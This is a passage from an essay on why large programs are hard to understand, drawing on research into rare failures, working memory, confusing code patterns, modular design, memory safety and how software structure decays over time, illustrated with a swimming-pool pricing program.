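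Fading also hides faults from the people who could fix them. Jahangirova and colleagues call such faults "nasty unexploded mines", because a slight change in circumstances can let the same error reach the output.

### Settings that are good enough

In *BINGO! Simple Optimizers Win Big if Problems Collapse to a Few Buckets*, Ganguly and Menzies (2025) examined 39 datasets, most of which record how well software performs under different settings. They grouped similar configurations to see how many distinct situations the data contained. Dividing four characteristics into eight ranges each gives 4,096 possible groups, but in one dataset of 10,000 configurations, only about 100 groups had anything in them.

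This result is less striking than it looks, because the researchers ignored very small groups, which they treated as noise. With four characteristics, a group had to contain at least eight configurations to count, so 10,000 configurations could fill at most 1,250 groups, and 1,000 could fill at most 125. This rule guarantees much of the shortfall. It also removes the rare cases that someone worried about safety would want to see.

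Ganguly and Menzies's later study, *How Low Can You Go?* (2025), gives stronger evidence for a narrower claim. They tried simple search methods on 127 tasks, such as making a database faster or predicting the health of a software project. After checking only a few dozen examples, these methods typically achieved more than 90 percent of the best known result.

If one configuration in 20 is satisfactory, 60 random trials have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, however many configurations there are. But if one configuration in a trillion is dangerous, the same 60 trials will almost certainly miss it. An engineer can therefore rely on a small sample to find a faster database configuration, but not to rule out a fatal one. Ganguly and Menzies say that their results apply to some tasks but not all, and that mission-critical work may demand more precision.

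Most users leave most settings alone. Ganguly and Menzies cite research on the Apache web server, the MySQL database and a storage system, in which 70 to 90 percent of users ignored 80 percent of the available settings, so most installations are much more alike than the number of options suggests. The few settings that people do change can still cause failures. Another study they cite traced more than 40 percent of failures in MySQL, Apache and the data-processing system Hadoop to configuration errors.

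### How software became reliable without proof

By the 1990s, people depended on large programs that nobody had proved correct, and most of the time these programs worked. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who had pioneered methods for proving programs correct, asked in a 1996 paper how software had become so reliable without proof. His answer was that programmers had adopted much the same methods as other engineers. They reviewed designs carefully, chose tests to expose likely faults, built in extra safeguards and kept removing errors from products already in wide use. He thought proof had played only a small direct part in large projects, although research into it had supplied many of the ideas behind good practice.

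Fixing the errors found in use makes the behaviours that many people encounter more dependable, but may improve the rest very little. If a word processor crashes whenever someone prints a page, its makers will hear about it within hours. A fault that appears only when someone prints a rare combination of fonts may survive for years. A long record of success is therefore good evidence that a program will keep working for people who use it as others have, but much weaker evidence for anyone who uses it differently. The Therac-25 had a record of safe treatments before it delivered a fatal one.

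### Rare events at a large scale

How much a rare fault matters depends partly on how often the program runs. Suppose an error has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring on each run. A swimming pool that runs the program once for each of its thousand daily visitors can expect the error about once in 2,700 years. An online service that runs it a billion times a day can expect the error about once a day, and has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing it within a week. The service's owner therefore has much more reason to understand the program's rare behaviours, although the code is equally hard to understand in both cases.

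These estimates assume that each run has an independent chance of going wrong. In practice, thousands of people's devices may receive the same unusual input on the same day, such as a date affected by a clock change or a public holiday. A behaviour that had not occurred in years can then occur on many of them at once.

### Attackers who look for the exception

Probabilities are even less helpful when someone chooses the inputs. Ghormley and colleagues consider a program with a 40-bit input, which has just over a trillion possible values, exactly one of which triggers an exploitable flaw. If a million random values arrived each day, it would take about 3,000 years on average to hit that one. But an attacker who knows the value and controls the input can succeed on the first attempt and every later one, because software normally responds the same way to the same input in the same state.

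An attacker making a million tries a second could test every possible value in 13 days, and one able to read the code might find the right value much sooner. The pool could reasonably accept a one-in-a-trillion fault in a calculator that only its cashier uses, but putting the same code on its website would be unwise.

Ghormley and colleagues acknowledge that repeatability also helps defenders a little. Once defenders know what triggers a flaw, they can usually reproduce it and design a remedy with confidence, but an attacker may know about the flaw first.

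The evidence about ordinary failures is much less reassuring when someone is attacking the software. A fault that requires nine unusual settings will seldom occur by accident, but an attacker who controls all nine can choose them. Most random disturbances to values in quicksort do no harm, but an attacker who could disturb any value would pick one of the three places where doing so always ruins the result.

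A flaw can also give a program states that its designer never had in mind. The security researcher Thomas Dullien described how this happens in a 2017 paper on *weird machines*. The designer imagines a machine with certain states and permitted moves between them, but the computer that runs the program can be in many other states. If a flaw puts it into one of these, it keeps carrying out the program's instructions without detecting an error, now on data that the designer never meant them to handle. The instructions and this data together behave like a new machine, which an attacker can in effect program by choosing further inputs.

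Suppose the pool prints membership cards with a program written in C, which doesn't automatically check whether data fit into the space reserved for them. The program reserves 20 bytes for the visitor's name and happens to store the price in the next bytes. A longer name overwrites the price, so a visitor who picks the right final characters can choose the price. The designer intended the name to affect only what appears on the card. If the program also stores the location of the instructions to run next nearby, a still longer name might make it run entirely different code.

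Such an attack can affect far more than the pool's prices, because a modern processor can run any program that its memory and speed allow. Ghormley and colleagues explain that attackers who exploit a flaw can often use all of the machine's capabilities, including functions that the original program never needed. Even with a short, accurate description of what the pool's software normally does, the pool's manager wouldn't know what an intruder could make the same computer do.

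Dullien also showed that some software can be designed so that an attacker gains no advantage even by corrupting its memory once. To show this, he had to consider the program's unintended states as well as its intended ones, which takes much more work than describing how the program behaves when nobody interferes with it.

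## What people can hold in mind when they read a program

To follow the pool program by hand, a reader has to remember the price so far, three facts about the visitor and the current line. Most people can manage that. With thirty discounts, the reader would have to remember thirty facts about the visitor, and few people could do that without paper. How much of a program a reader understands therefore depends on their memory and time as well as on the number of behaviours.

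### Stopping at "good enough"

Economists in the 1950s commonly assumed that people know all their options, work out what follows from each and choose the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence of anyone doing this in a complicated real decision. He proposed that people consider options one at a time and take the first that reaches their *aspiration level*, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first person who offers at least that much. Simon later named this *satisficing*. The phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International.

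Simon also calculated what a perfectly informed seller would do. Each day, the seller would refuse any offer below the average price they could expect by waiting and continuing to choose well. This calculation requires the probability of every future offer, which real sellers don't know. A programmer reviewing code has a similar problem, because working out the best moment to stop would require knowing how many faults remain and how long each would take to find.

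Satisficing, which means settling for a good option instead of searching for the best one, can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can go about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for moves that led to clearly won positions, he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100 of these.

A programmer who wants to know why one visitor got a negative fee can search in the same way and stop at the cause. But the method doesn't suit a reviewer who wants to know whether the fee is *ever* negative, because they may see a few sensible fees and stop looking too soon.

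Simon, who wasn't writing about programmers, thought that aspiration levels rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't. If code reviewers behave like this, they will accept weaker reasons for trusting code that is harder to follow, which is often the code that most needs checking. But Simon allowed that persistent people widen their search instead of lowering their standards.

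In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian complain that Simon's work describes how limited reasoners behave but gives no general account of how they should. They judge a reasoner against the procedure that would give the best results within its limits, averaged over the situations it will meet. By that standard, a reviewer with an hour could be blamed for spending it on the easiest file, but not simply for missing some faults.

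### Seven items or four

*Working memory* holds the information a person is currently using. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at "seven, plus or minus two" items. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) think this limit underlies half a century of programming methods, although they accept that those methods also have other benefits. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated the capacity at about four items and argued that people reach seven partly by silently repeating the items or grouping them.

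Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, tested the limit of working memory in people who could read Python. They recruited 15 people for each of four online experiments. In one, they showed participants ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then asked for the values in random order. People remembered 6.5 values on average when the names were letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the 15 averaged nine or more. The instructions forbade taking notes, but that is hard to enforce online.

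In another experiment, people worked through an 11-line program while seeing only one line at a time. Each line defined a new variable using earlier ones, as in `t = x - 1`, and people had to type its value. On average, they made their first mistake at about line eight. Of 101 mistakes, 53 could be explained by confusing one variable's value with another's. These mix-ups tended to come later in the program than arithmetic errors. They may also be harder to notice than forgetting, because a reader who remembers the wrong number has no obvious reason to look back.

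Programmers can normally look back at earlier lines, so Crichton and colleagues also let people see whole programs, with every line blurred except the one under the mouse pointer. In 55 percent of the trials, people went to the last line first and looked up values as they needed them. On average, this took 1.37 more visits per line than working down from the top. Jumping around to follow a question adds work because the reader must also remember where the question came from.

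These programs did random arithmetic and had no purpose, which removed the main advantage of experienced readers. Experts remember meaningful *chunks*, groups of details recognised as one thing. In 1973 William Chase and Simon reported that a chess master who saw a real position for five seconds could reconstruct much more of it than a beginner could. The master lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. In a 1981 experiment by Katherine McKeithen and colleagues, expert programmers remembered more of a normal program than beginners did, but not more of one with its lines in scrambled order.

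Take these three lines:

```
old = a
a = b
b = old
```

An experienced programmer sees that three instructions swap the values of `a` and `b` and has one thing to remember, while a beginner may have to remember each instruction separately. A chess expert knows about 30,000 patterns, by an estimate that Simon helped produce, and an experienced programmer presumably knows many too.

Chunks also make some mistakes easier to miss. If the last line were `b = a`, both variables would end up with the same value, but a reader who had already recognised a swap might not check that line. More importantly, learning more chunks doesn't remove the limit on how many a person can consider together. An expert may see each of the pool's discounts as one chunk and still have to work out what happens when thirty of them interact.

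### Very small patterns that mislead readers

People can misread code even when it makes almost no demand on memory. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, collected tiny patterns that they called *atoms of confusion*. One kind appears in this line of C:

```
ticket = next++;
```

A program might number visitors' tickets with the line `ticket = next++;`. If `next` is 7, the visitor gets ticket 7 and `next` becomes 8, but a reader might reasonably think that the visitor gets ticket 8. Writing `ticket = next;` and then `next = next + 1;` does the same job and is harder to misread. In an experiment with 73 participants, Gopstein and colleagues found that people misunderstood code with patterns like the one-line version significantly more often than equivalent code without them. Style guides recommend some of these patterns.

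In *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), Aniche and a colleague repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students. Each student read seven short programs and wrote down the output they expected. For seven of the 14 patterns tested, students were 2.7 to 56 times as likely to make a mistake as with the clearer version. The experiment didn't show the same for the other seven, and some patterns that confuse students may be ones that professionals have learned to read.

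However, these patterns are common in professional code. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted 15 kinds in 14 popular C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, and found one every 23 lines on average. At that rate, a 1,000-line program would have about 43. If a careful reader interpreted each one correctly 99 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, the chance of misreading at least one would be about 35 percent. The patterns also correlated strongly with bug fixes, and *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites similar findings for Java. The correlation doesn't establish that the patterns cause bugs, since difficult code may contain more of both.

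Predicting a program's output is also an imperfect test of understanding. In *Thinking aloud about confusing code*, researchers listened to students and professionals explain their reasoning as they worked through such code. Some reached the right answer without understanding the code, and others understood it but still got the answer wrong. For example, a reader who misunderstands `next++` could make an arithmetic slip that cancels out the first mistake. The error rates from the other experiments are therefore only a rough guide to how often people misunderstand code.

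### What reading costs

In a study published in 2018, Xin Xia and colleagues recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers for 3,148 working hours and estimated that they spent about 58 percent of their time trying to understand programs. The exact percentage is uncertain because the researchers inferred it from which windows people used and what they did in them. If it is roughly right, developers spend more of their day reading code than writing it, and most still know only part of the code around them.

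In 2014 Janet Siegmund and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 people while they worked out what short programs did. This task increased activity in five brain regions that other research had linked to working memory, attention and language, compared with looking for simple syntax errors. In 2021 Norman Peitek and colleagues scanned 19 people and compared the results with 41 measures of code complexity. The measures explained the readers' difficulty only to a limited degree. Longer code required more attention, and code with more different names and symbols put more load on working memory.

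That second result fits an argument by Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025) in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*. They think most measures of program complexity, including McCabe's, largely estimate how much a reader has to remember, whether or not their inventors intended this. A measure based on the code alone can't account for the chunks that a particular reader already knows, which may be one reason it predicts difficulty poorly. Scans can show that someone is working hard, but not that they have understood a program correctly.

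### Correct explanations that make people worse

A short argument can cover a huge number of runs, as the sum of the discounts does, but it also has to be short enough for the person who will use it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, studied this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players captured territories on three islands.

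A computer had learned rules for winning a game in one, two or three moves and expressed them as short logical statements. The rule for winning in two moves was to create two lines that each needed one more territory, so that the opponent could block only one, while leaving the opponent with no such line. All participants practised on sample positions and saw the correct answers, and half also received explanations based on the rules. The main comparison covered 58 people with middling scores at the start, 29 in each group.

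The explanations helped people with positions they could win in two moves (p = 0.028), but people did worse on three-move wins after reading the explanations for them (p = 0.005). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. A common correction for testing three kinds of position would require a value below about 0.017, which only the harmful effect meets.

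Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only if it is simple enough for people to absorb and takes less mental effort to use than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saved no effort and made no clear difference. The three-move rule took seven statements to write out in full, but people's descriptions of their own strategies suggested that they could handle only two to four. Remembering half of a correct rule may lead to worse play than just looking at the board.

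Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and a small student group playing the island game gave no clear result either. A later experiment, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), found that people learned a sorting strategy better when its concepts came in order of increasing complexity. So the harm from a long rule may depend partly on how it is taught. Still, anyone who adds a complete and accurate explanation to make software understandable should test whether people can use the explanation.

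### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of familiar devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants gave themselves lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

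The safety researcher Robin Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, thinks the illusion also affects engineers and the people who review their work. A reviewer may think they understand a system because the account of it is familiar or well written. Bloomfield proposes that everyone involved in a critical decision should write down what they understand, so that others can challenge it. Rozenblit and Keil did not test programmers, but extending their result to them is plausible. Code may encourage the illusion, because each line can be easy to read even when the whole program is hard to understand.

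A question about all the program's runs, such as what the lowest possible fee is, would be a better test than asking for an explanation, which may not expose the problem. The pool's programmer could explain every line without knowing about the negative fee.

### A program as large as a mind

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) applied these limits to the study of the mind. Many researchers believed that a human mind works like a program. Cherniak argued that if so, people might one day have the correct program for the mind and be unable to establish that it was correct.

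He began by estimating how much the program would contain. A person lives for about 36 million minutes and spends a third of them in dreamless sleep. If one in ten of the remaining minutes leaves a lasting memory, that makes over two million memories. He then added words, facts, goals, visual patterns and movements to reach a total of about three million items, and allowed for up to ten million. With 100 statements of code for each item, the largest version would have a billion statements, 100 times the planned size of the software for the US missile defence programme of the 1980s. The software engineer David Parnas had publicly argued that the missile defence software could never be trustworthy.

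A program is hard to understand because its statements interact, not just because it is large. A computer disk can hold far more data than a program contains, but its parts are nearly independent, so engineers can test a sample of them. To show how quickly the combinations multiply, Cherniak imagined a computer checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent by trying every combination of true and false. Even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, and had been running since the Big Bang, it would not have finished checking 138 independent beliefs.

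Programmers can limit interactions by dividing software into parts. Cherniak thought this would work less well for a mind, where a change to one belief may affect many others. He also expected the mind's program to be a patchwork of special-purpose methods that are fast but sometimes wrong, because perfectly reliable reasoning would take too long. One would then have to judge the program by whether it is right often enough in the situations that matter, rather than by whether it is free of errors, and nobody has a complete list of those situations.

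Parnas did not expect much help from proof either. He had seen proofs only for programs well under 500 lines. A proof about a very large program would also be very large, and people would make mistakes in checking it. Studies at the time suggested that about one fault per 100 statements remained even after proper testing. At that rate, the billion-statement program would contain ten million faults.

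Parts of this argument are outdated. Going through every combination is the slowest way to check beliefs for consistency. Programs called SAT solvers can now settle many such problems with thousands of statements by ruling out huge groups of combinations at once, though they still fail on others. People also no longer have to check long proofs line by line. For example, a computer checked the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver number. The fault rate comes from ordinary programs of the 1980s and may not apply to a completely different kind of program.

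His point about acceptable errors has held up better. A faster computer can go through more cases, but someone still has to describe which mistakes people would tolerate. The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Cherniak applied it to programs with the unwieldy structure of a mind, not to every very large program, and he expected people to be able to understand the general plan and the smaller parts. He also left open the possibility that a much simpler program might match human intelligence. His argument is therefore more about the kind of arbitrary, interconnected detail that Brooks also blamed for the difficulty of software than about size.

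### Knowledge that leaves with the team

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the most important product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of how the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how to change it sensibly. He called this knowledge a *theory* and thought that code and documents could express only some of it.

Naur described a team that had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. A second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the code, thorough documentation and advice from the original team, but several of their proposed changes ignored features designed for such extensions and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested easy alternatives. Years later, after other programmers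 had taken over without their advice, the old structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the code still runs. He thought a new team could not recover the theory from documents alone, and would often do better to write a new program. Wang and colleagues similarly note that in present-day software, the reason for an odd shortcut may exist only in a developer's memory.

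If the pool's programmer leaves, a successor can still learn from the code that a child member pays −1 euro in the evening, but not whether this was an oversight or a refund the manager requested. When a team leaves, therefore, the knowledge lost is mainly of what the program is for and which changes would fit its design.

People can sometimes work out what a program can do without help from whoever wrote it. Security analysts regularly do this with malicious software. People also eventually proved how the hardest five-rule Turing machines behave, although these had no designers with a theory to pass on. Naur's conclusion also rests on a few cases from his own experience, and many long-lived programs have survived a complete change of staff. But the new staff have to spend time rebuilding what their predecessors knew, and a company that replaces its programmers may not budget for this.

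### Whether anyone needs to know the whole

One could reply that these limits don't matter much, because teams write large programs. Nobody knows how to make every part of an airliner, but people build safe ones. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed dividing a decision among specialists as one of the main ways people cope with problems too large for one mind, and he saw modern organisations as machinery for doing so.

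Simon had also seen that people with different jobs can understand the same thing differently, and that this can cause conflict. In the 1930s he studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department managed together. The two officials in charge seemed to agree on their aims, but they argued constantly about how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. One saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place for children to play together. In a later study, Simon and a colleague gave executives the same description of a company and asked about its main problem. Sales executives tended to name sales, while manufacturing executives tended to name internal organisation.

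Specialists in software may likewise notice the problems in their own part. If three programmers each write one of the pool's discounts, each can know their own two lines perfectly and test them on a visitor who qualifies for no other discount. Each discount is correct on its own, and the negative fee they produce together is no single programmer's mistake. Adding a fourth programmer would not help unless that person's job included checking how the discounts combine.

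The reply is much stronger when specialists can rely on precise statements about each other's work. Cherniak cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who reported estimates that journals published 200,000 theorems a year and doubted that any living mathematician could understand everything being written. Mathematicians can still use a theorem without studying its proof, because they can read in its statement exactly when it applies and what follows. The pool's three programmers had no such statement, because nobody had written down that the discounts together must not exceed 12 euros.

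## Dividing a program into parts that can be understood one at a time

If each of the pool's three programmers had written down the most their discount could take off, anyone could have added up 6, 4 and 3 without reading the code. Builders of large programs depend on this kind of shortcut. They divide a program into parts, describe each part briefly and work from the descriptions. This helps only if the descriptions are true and include what the reader needs to know.

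### Ten components with ten branches each

Suppose a program has ten components that run one after another, each with ten independent yes/no branches. Together they allow 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A reader who studied one path per second would need about 4 × 10²² years. But each component has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, so a reader who could study the components separately would have 10,240 paths to study, which would take less than three hours at the same speed.

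An *interface* is the part of a component that other components may rely on, such as the data it accepts and the results it returns. Studying the components separately is valid if they affect one another only through their interfaces, each interface's description is true of every run of the program, and the answer to the reader's question follows from those descriptions.

Suppose each of the ten components adds one item to a bill, and the reader has checked that each item always costs between 0 and 5 euros. The total is then between 0 and 50 euros on all 2¹⁰⁰ paths. But to find out whether the total can be exactly 37 euros, the reader would need details that the descriptions leave out.

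Dividing the program helps less if components depend on one another in other ways. Suppose each of the ten components also branches on nine yes/no facts, one set by each of the other components. Each component then has 19 branches and 524,288 paths. That makes about 5.2 million paths in total, still far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. The greater danger is that a reader will assume those nine facts never change, check only 1,024 paths per component and miss the rest.

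### Rooms that barely affect one another

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm within hours, but the rooms will take days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by the average temperatures of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

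Simon used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why such systems might be common. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, so he loses only the group he is working on when he answers a call. Simon roughly estimated that if there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation with the same model gives a ratio closer to 2,000, because Tempus adds a part about 2.3 million times for each finished watch and Hora about 1,170 times.

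The parable is about building things, and Simon applied it mainly to evolution. He separately concluded that people can understand and describe a nearly decomposable system without following every interaction between the details of different parts. He also suggested that the world may seem to be organised this way partly because people fail to notice or understand anything that isn't.

Software, unlike a building, is discrete, so a single bit passed between two components can completely change what the second one does. Programmers therefore have to restrict what can pass through even small or seldom-used connections.

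### One way in and one way out

Many programmers in the 1960s used an instruction called `goto`, which makes a program jump to another place in its code. Dijkstra argued against it in a 1968 letter. He thought people are much better at grasping fixed relationships than at picturing processes that unfold over time, so the text of a program should correspond closely to the order in which its instructions run.

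In the pool program, the run reaches line 8 only if the visitor arrived in the evening. If the program contained `goto` instructions, a run might jump to line 8 without passing that test, and a reader would have to check every `goto` before drawing that conclusion.

*Structured programming*, which Dijkstra promoted, builds programs from sequences, choices and loops, ideally with one way into each block and one way out. A reader can then summarise a block and move on to the next. Lines 3 and 4, for example, either lower the price by 6 euros or leave it unchanged. McCabe's 25 `if` statements produce 33.5 million paths, but a reader who summarises them one at a time considers only 50 outcomes. As with the ten components, this works only if each summary keeps whatever the reader will need later.

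### Hiding the decisions that are likely to change

Structured programming makes a piece of code easier to follow, but it doesn't determine where to divide a large program. David Parnas, who later criticised the missile defence software, compared two ways of dividing one program in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). The program makes an alphabetical index in which every line of a text appears once for each of its words, rotated so that the word comes first. For example, "Pool opening hours" also appears as "opening hours Pool" and "hours Pool opening".

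The usual approach was to give each step its own *module*, with one for reading the lines, another for rotating them, and so on. Parnas's alternative was to have each module hide a design decision from the others. A storage module, for instance, would supply any character on request without revealing how it stored the text. He then considered five decisions that a programmer might later want to change:

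| Decision | Modules to change if divided by steps | Modules to change if divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | All | Storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotated lines instead of full copies | Rotation, sorting and output | Rotation |
| Sorting the whole list at once | Several, with difficulty | Sorting |

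The computer might run the same instructions under either division, but the difference matters to the people who write, read and change the program. Parnas called his approach *information hiding*.

He had little evidence that it makes programs easier to understand. He noted that under the first division, a reader has to know something about three other modules to understand the output module. He said the second division avoids this, but called that "my subjective judgment". His example was also much smaller than the systems he was concerned about, since a good programmer could have written it in a week or two.

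Parnas also found a mistake in his own design, even though he had tried to reveal as little as possible about each module. He had specified the order in which the rotation module lists its lines, although the other modules didn't need this information. This ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start and needed no separate sorting.

The pool could apply the same idea by letting a single function change the price:

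```
def reduce(price, amount):
    return max(0, price - amount)
```

This function returns the reduced price or zero, whichever is larger. If every discount uses it and no other code changes the price, the price can never be negative, however many discounts there are. A statement like this, which stays true throughout every run, is called an *invariant*. Under those conditions, a reader can confirm it from two lines of code, but Python doesn't prevent a programmer from writing another line that changes the price directly.

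### Languages that rule out whole classes of behaviour

Some programming languages enforce restrictions of this kind automatically. A *type* specifies which kind of data a variable can hold. In languages that check types before a program runs, a programmer who tries to subtract a visitor's name from the price gets an error message. The check covers every run, so programmers don't have to consider what would happen if the price were a piece of text.

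However, types prevent only the errors their rules cover. In C, a programmer could store the fee as an unsigned 32-bit number, which can't be negative. A child member who came in the evening would then owe 4,294,967,295 euros, because C continues down from the largest possible number when subtraction takes an unsigned number below zero.

*Memory safety* means that a program can't read or write memory outside the areas meant for the data it is handling. Without it, a mistake in any component can affect any other, as with the long name on the pool's membership card, and we can no longer rely on the reduction from 2¹⁰⁰ paths to 10,240. Memory-safe languages reject a program that breaks this rule or stop it before it does damage.

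Google's Android operating system provides the best-known evidence on how much this helps. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, which gives programmers similar control over the machine to C and C++. According to Google (2024), memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 to fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

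Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. According to Google, vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code because people gradually find and fix those in older code. It estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Writing new features in safer languages therefore reduces the total number of vulnerabilities quickly, even if nobody rewrites the old code. Google was also improving its existing C and C++ code at the same time, so the new languages may not account for all of the reduction.

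Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android had about five million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, which the team fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code over the years. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. But even if fifty more were found, the rate would be only about a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

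Rust's guarantee has an exception for code that programmers mark as `unsafe` because it needs operations the language can't check. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and everyone else depends on the programmers who wrote them having been careful. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, November 2026) reported memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries, the ready-made code that Rust programs rely on. Ordinary code with no `unsafe` blocks could trigger some of them. Memory safety has greatly reduced the amount of code in which such a mistake can start, but a mistake in the remaining code can affect programs whose programmers followed all the rules.

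### How modular real programs are

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin mapped which files in the Linux kernel and the Mozilla web browser depended on which others, to measure how well each program was divided. One measure was the share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. In a chain of ten files where each depends on the next, a change to the last could affect all ten, but only five if a programmer splits the chain in the middle.

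Mozilla was at first less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and afterwards it was more modular than Linux. Programmers can therefore make a large program more modular after it already works. The study that compared the two programs measured links between files, but did not test whether people understood the new Mozilla better.

*Hidden Structure* (2013), by Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, applied similar methods to a large sample of software releases and found that most had a large core of files that all depended on one another, directly or indirectly. This finding supports an objection by the physicist Konrad Hinsen, who writes that the architecture Simon described is uncommon in software and that current tools don't seem to support it. Dependencies between files don't always make a program hard to understand, since two files may depend on each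 other through a simple and reliable interface. But a reader can't learn everything that affects a file in such a core by reading that file alone.

### Details that get past the interface

In 2002 the software developer Joel Spolsky popularised the term *leaky abstraction* for a simplified description that fails to hide the details beneath it. One of his examples was TCP, a set of rules that lets programs exchange data over the internet as if the connection were reliable. TCP resends lost data, but it can't deliver data through a cut cable.

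The pool would have a similar problem if it moved its price list to a computer in another city. The function that fetches the price could keep the same interface, but it might now take ten seconds or fail. A programmer who had read only that it "returns today's price" would have no reason to prepare for either. Whoever maintains the function could add delays and failures to the description, but each addition gives readers more to consider, and the purpose of an interface is to spare them such detail.

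### Features that are correct only on their own

Two components that each work as described can also conflict when used together. Telephone engineers found many cases of this problem, called *feature interaction*. Call waiting plays a tone to a person who is already on the phone when a second call arrives. One form of call forwarding sends that second call to another number instead. If a customer has both features, the telephone company has to decide which one applies. Neither feature contains a mistake, and a programmer who studied every path through one of them wouldn't find the conflict.

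People can look for such conflicts by comparing descriptions instead of code, which is much less work, but the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Some conflicts, like the pool's negative fee, involve three features, and a hundred features make 161,700 groups of three. Each conflict found may need its own rule, such as giving call waiting priority. These rules are arbitrary details of the kind that Brooks considered essential to software, and they don't belong naturally to either feature.

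### How the division decays

A program that is well divided at first may not stay that way. In *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, a study from the late 1970s, Belady and Lehman followed several programs through years of changes. One was IBM's OS/360 operating system, which had grown to about 3.5 million lines and 6,300 modules. They proposed that a program in use keeps changing, and that its structure becomes more disordered unless people work specifically to prevent this. They called this disorder entropy, after the physical quantity.

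They measured it by how many of a system's modules each change affected. In both systems for which they reported a trend, changes spread more widely as the system aged. The OS/360 team handled about 11 modules a day throughout the system's life. At that rate, a team can make five or six changes a day if each affects two modules, but only about one if each affects ten.

Belady and Lehman thought the decay came from decisions that were each sensible on their own. Changing a few lines nearly always takes less work than redesigning a component, and a team repairing a fault is under pressure to finish. Two programmers may agree to bypass an interface and let one component use another's data directly because it is quicker. A new feature may also span several components, and managers can't reorganise the whole program for each one. Belady and Lehman considered structured programming necessary but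 not sufficient, because urgent repairs tend to break its rules.

Dividing a program into modules can also multiply the number of versions of it in use. Some of IBM's customers declined repairs for faults that didn't affect them, so old and new versions of the same module remained in use. Ten modules with two versions each can be combined into 1,024 different programs, and a repair that works in one of them may fail in another.

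Belady and Lehman studied only a few systems, all from the early decades of computing. The comparison with entropy is also only an analogy, because managers can set aside time for programmers to reduce a program's disorder. The Mozilla redesign is an example of the work that Belady and Lehman said could restore a program's structure. Such work adds no new features, so it is easy to postpone.

### Whether division changes the rate of growth

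In *Agentic Software*, Cao (2026) makes the more general objection that dividing software into components with clean interfaces "reduces the constant factor but does not change the asymptotic behavior". In other words, division might make a program a thousand times easier to understand, but the difficulty would still multiply just as quickly as the program got larger.

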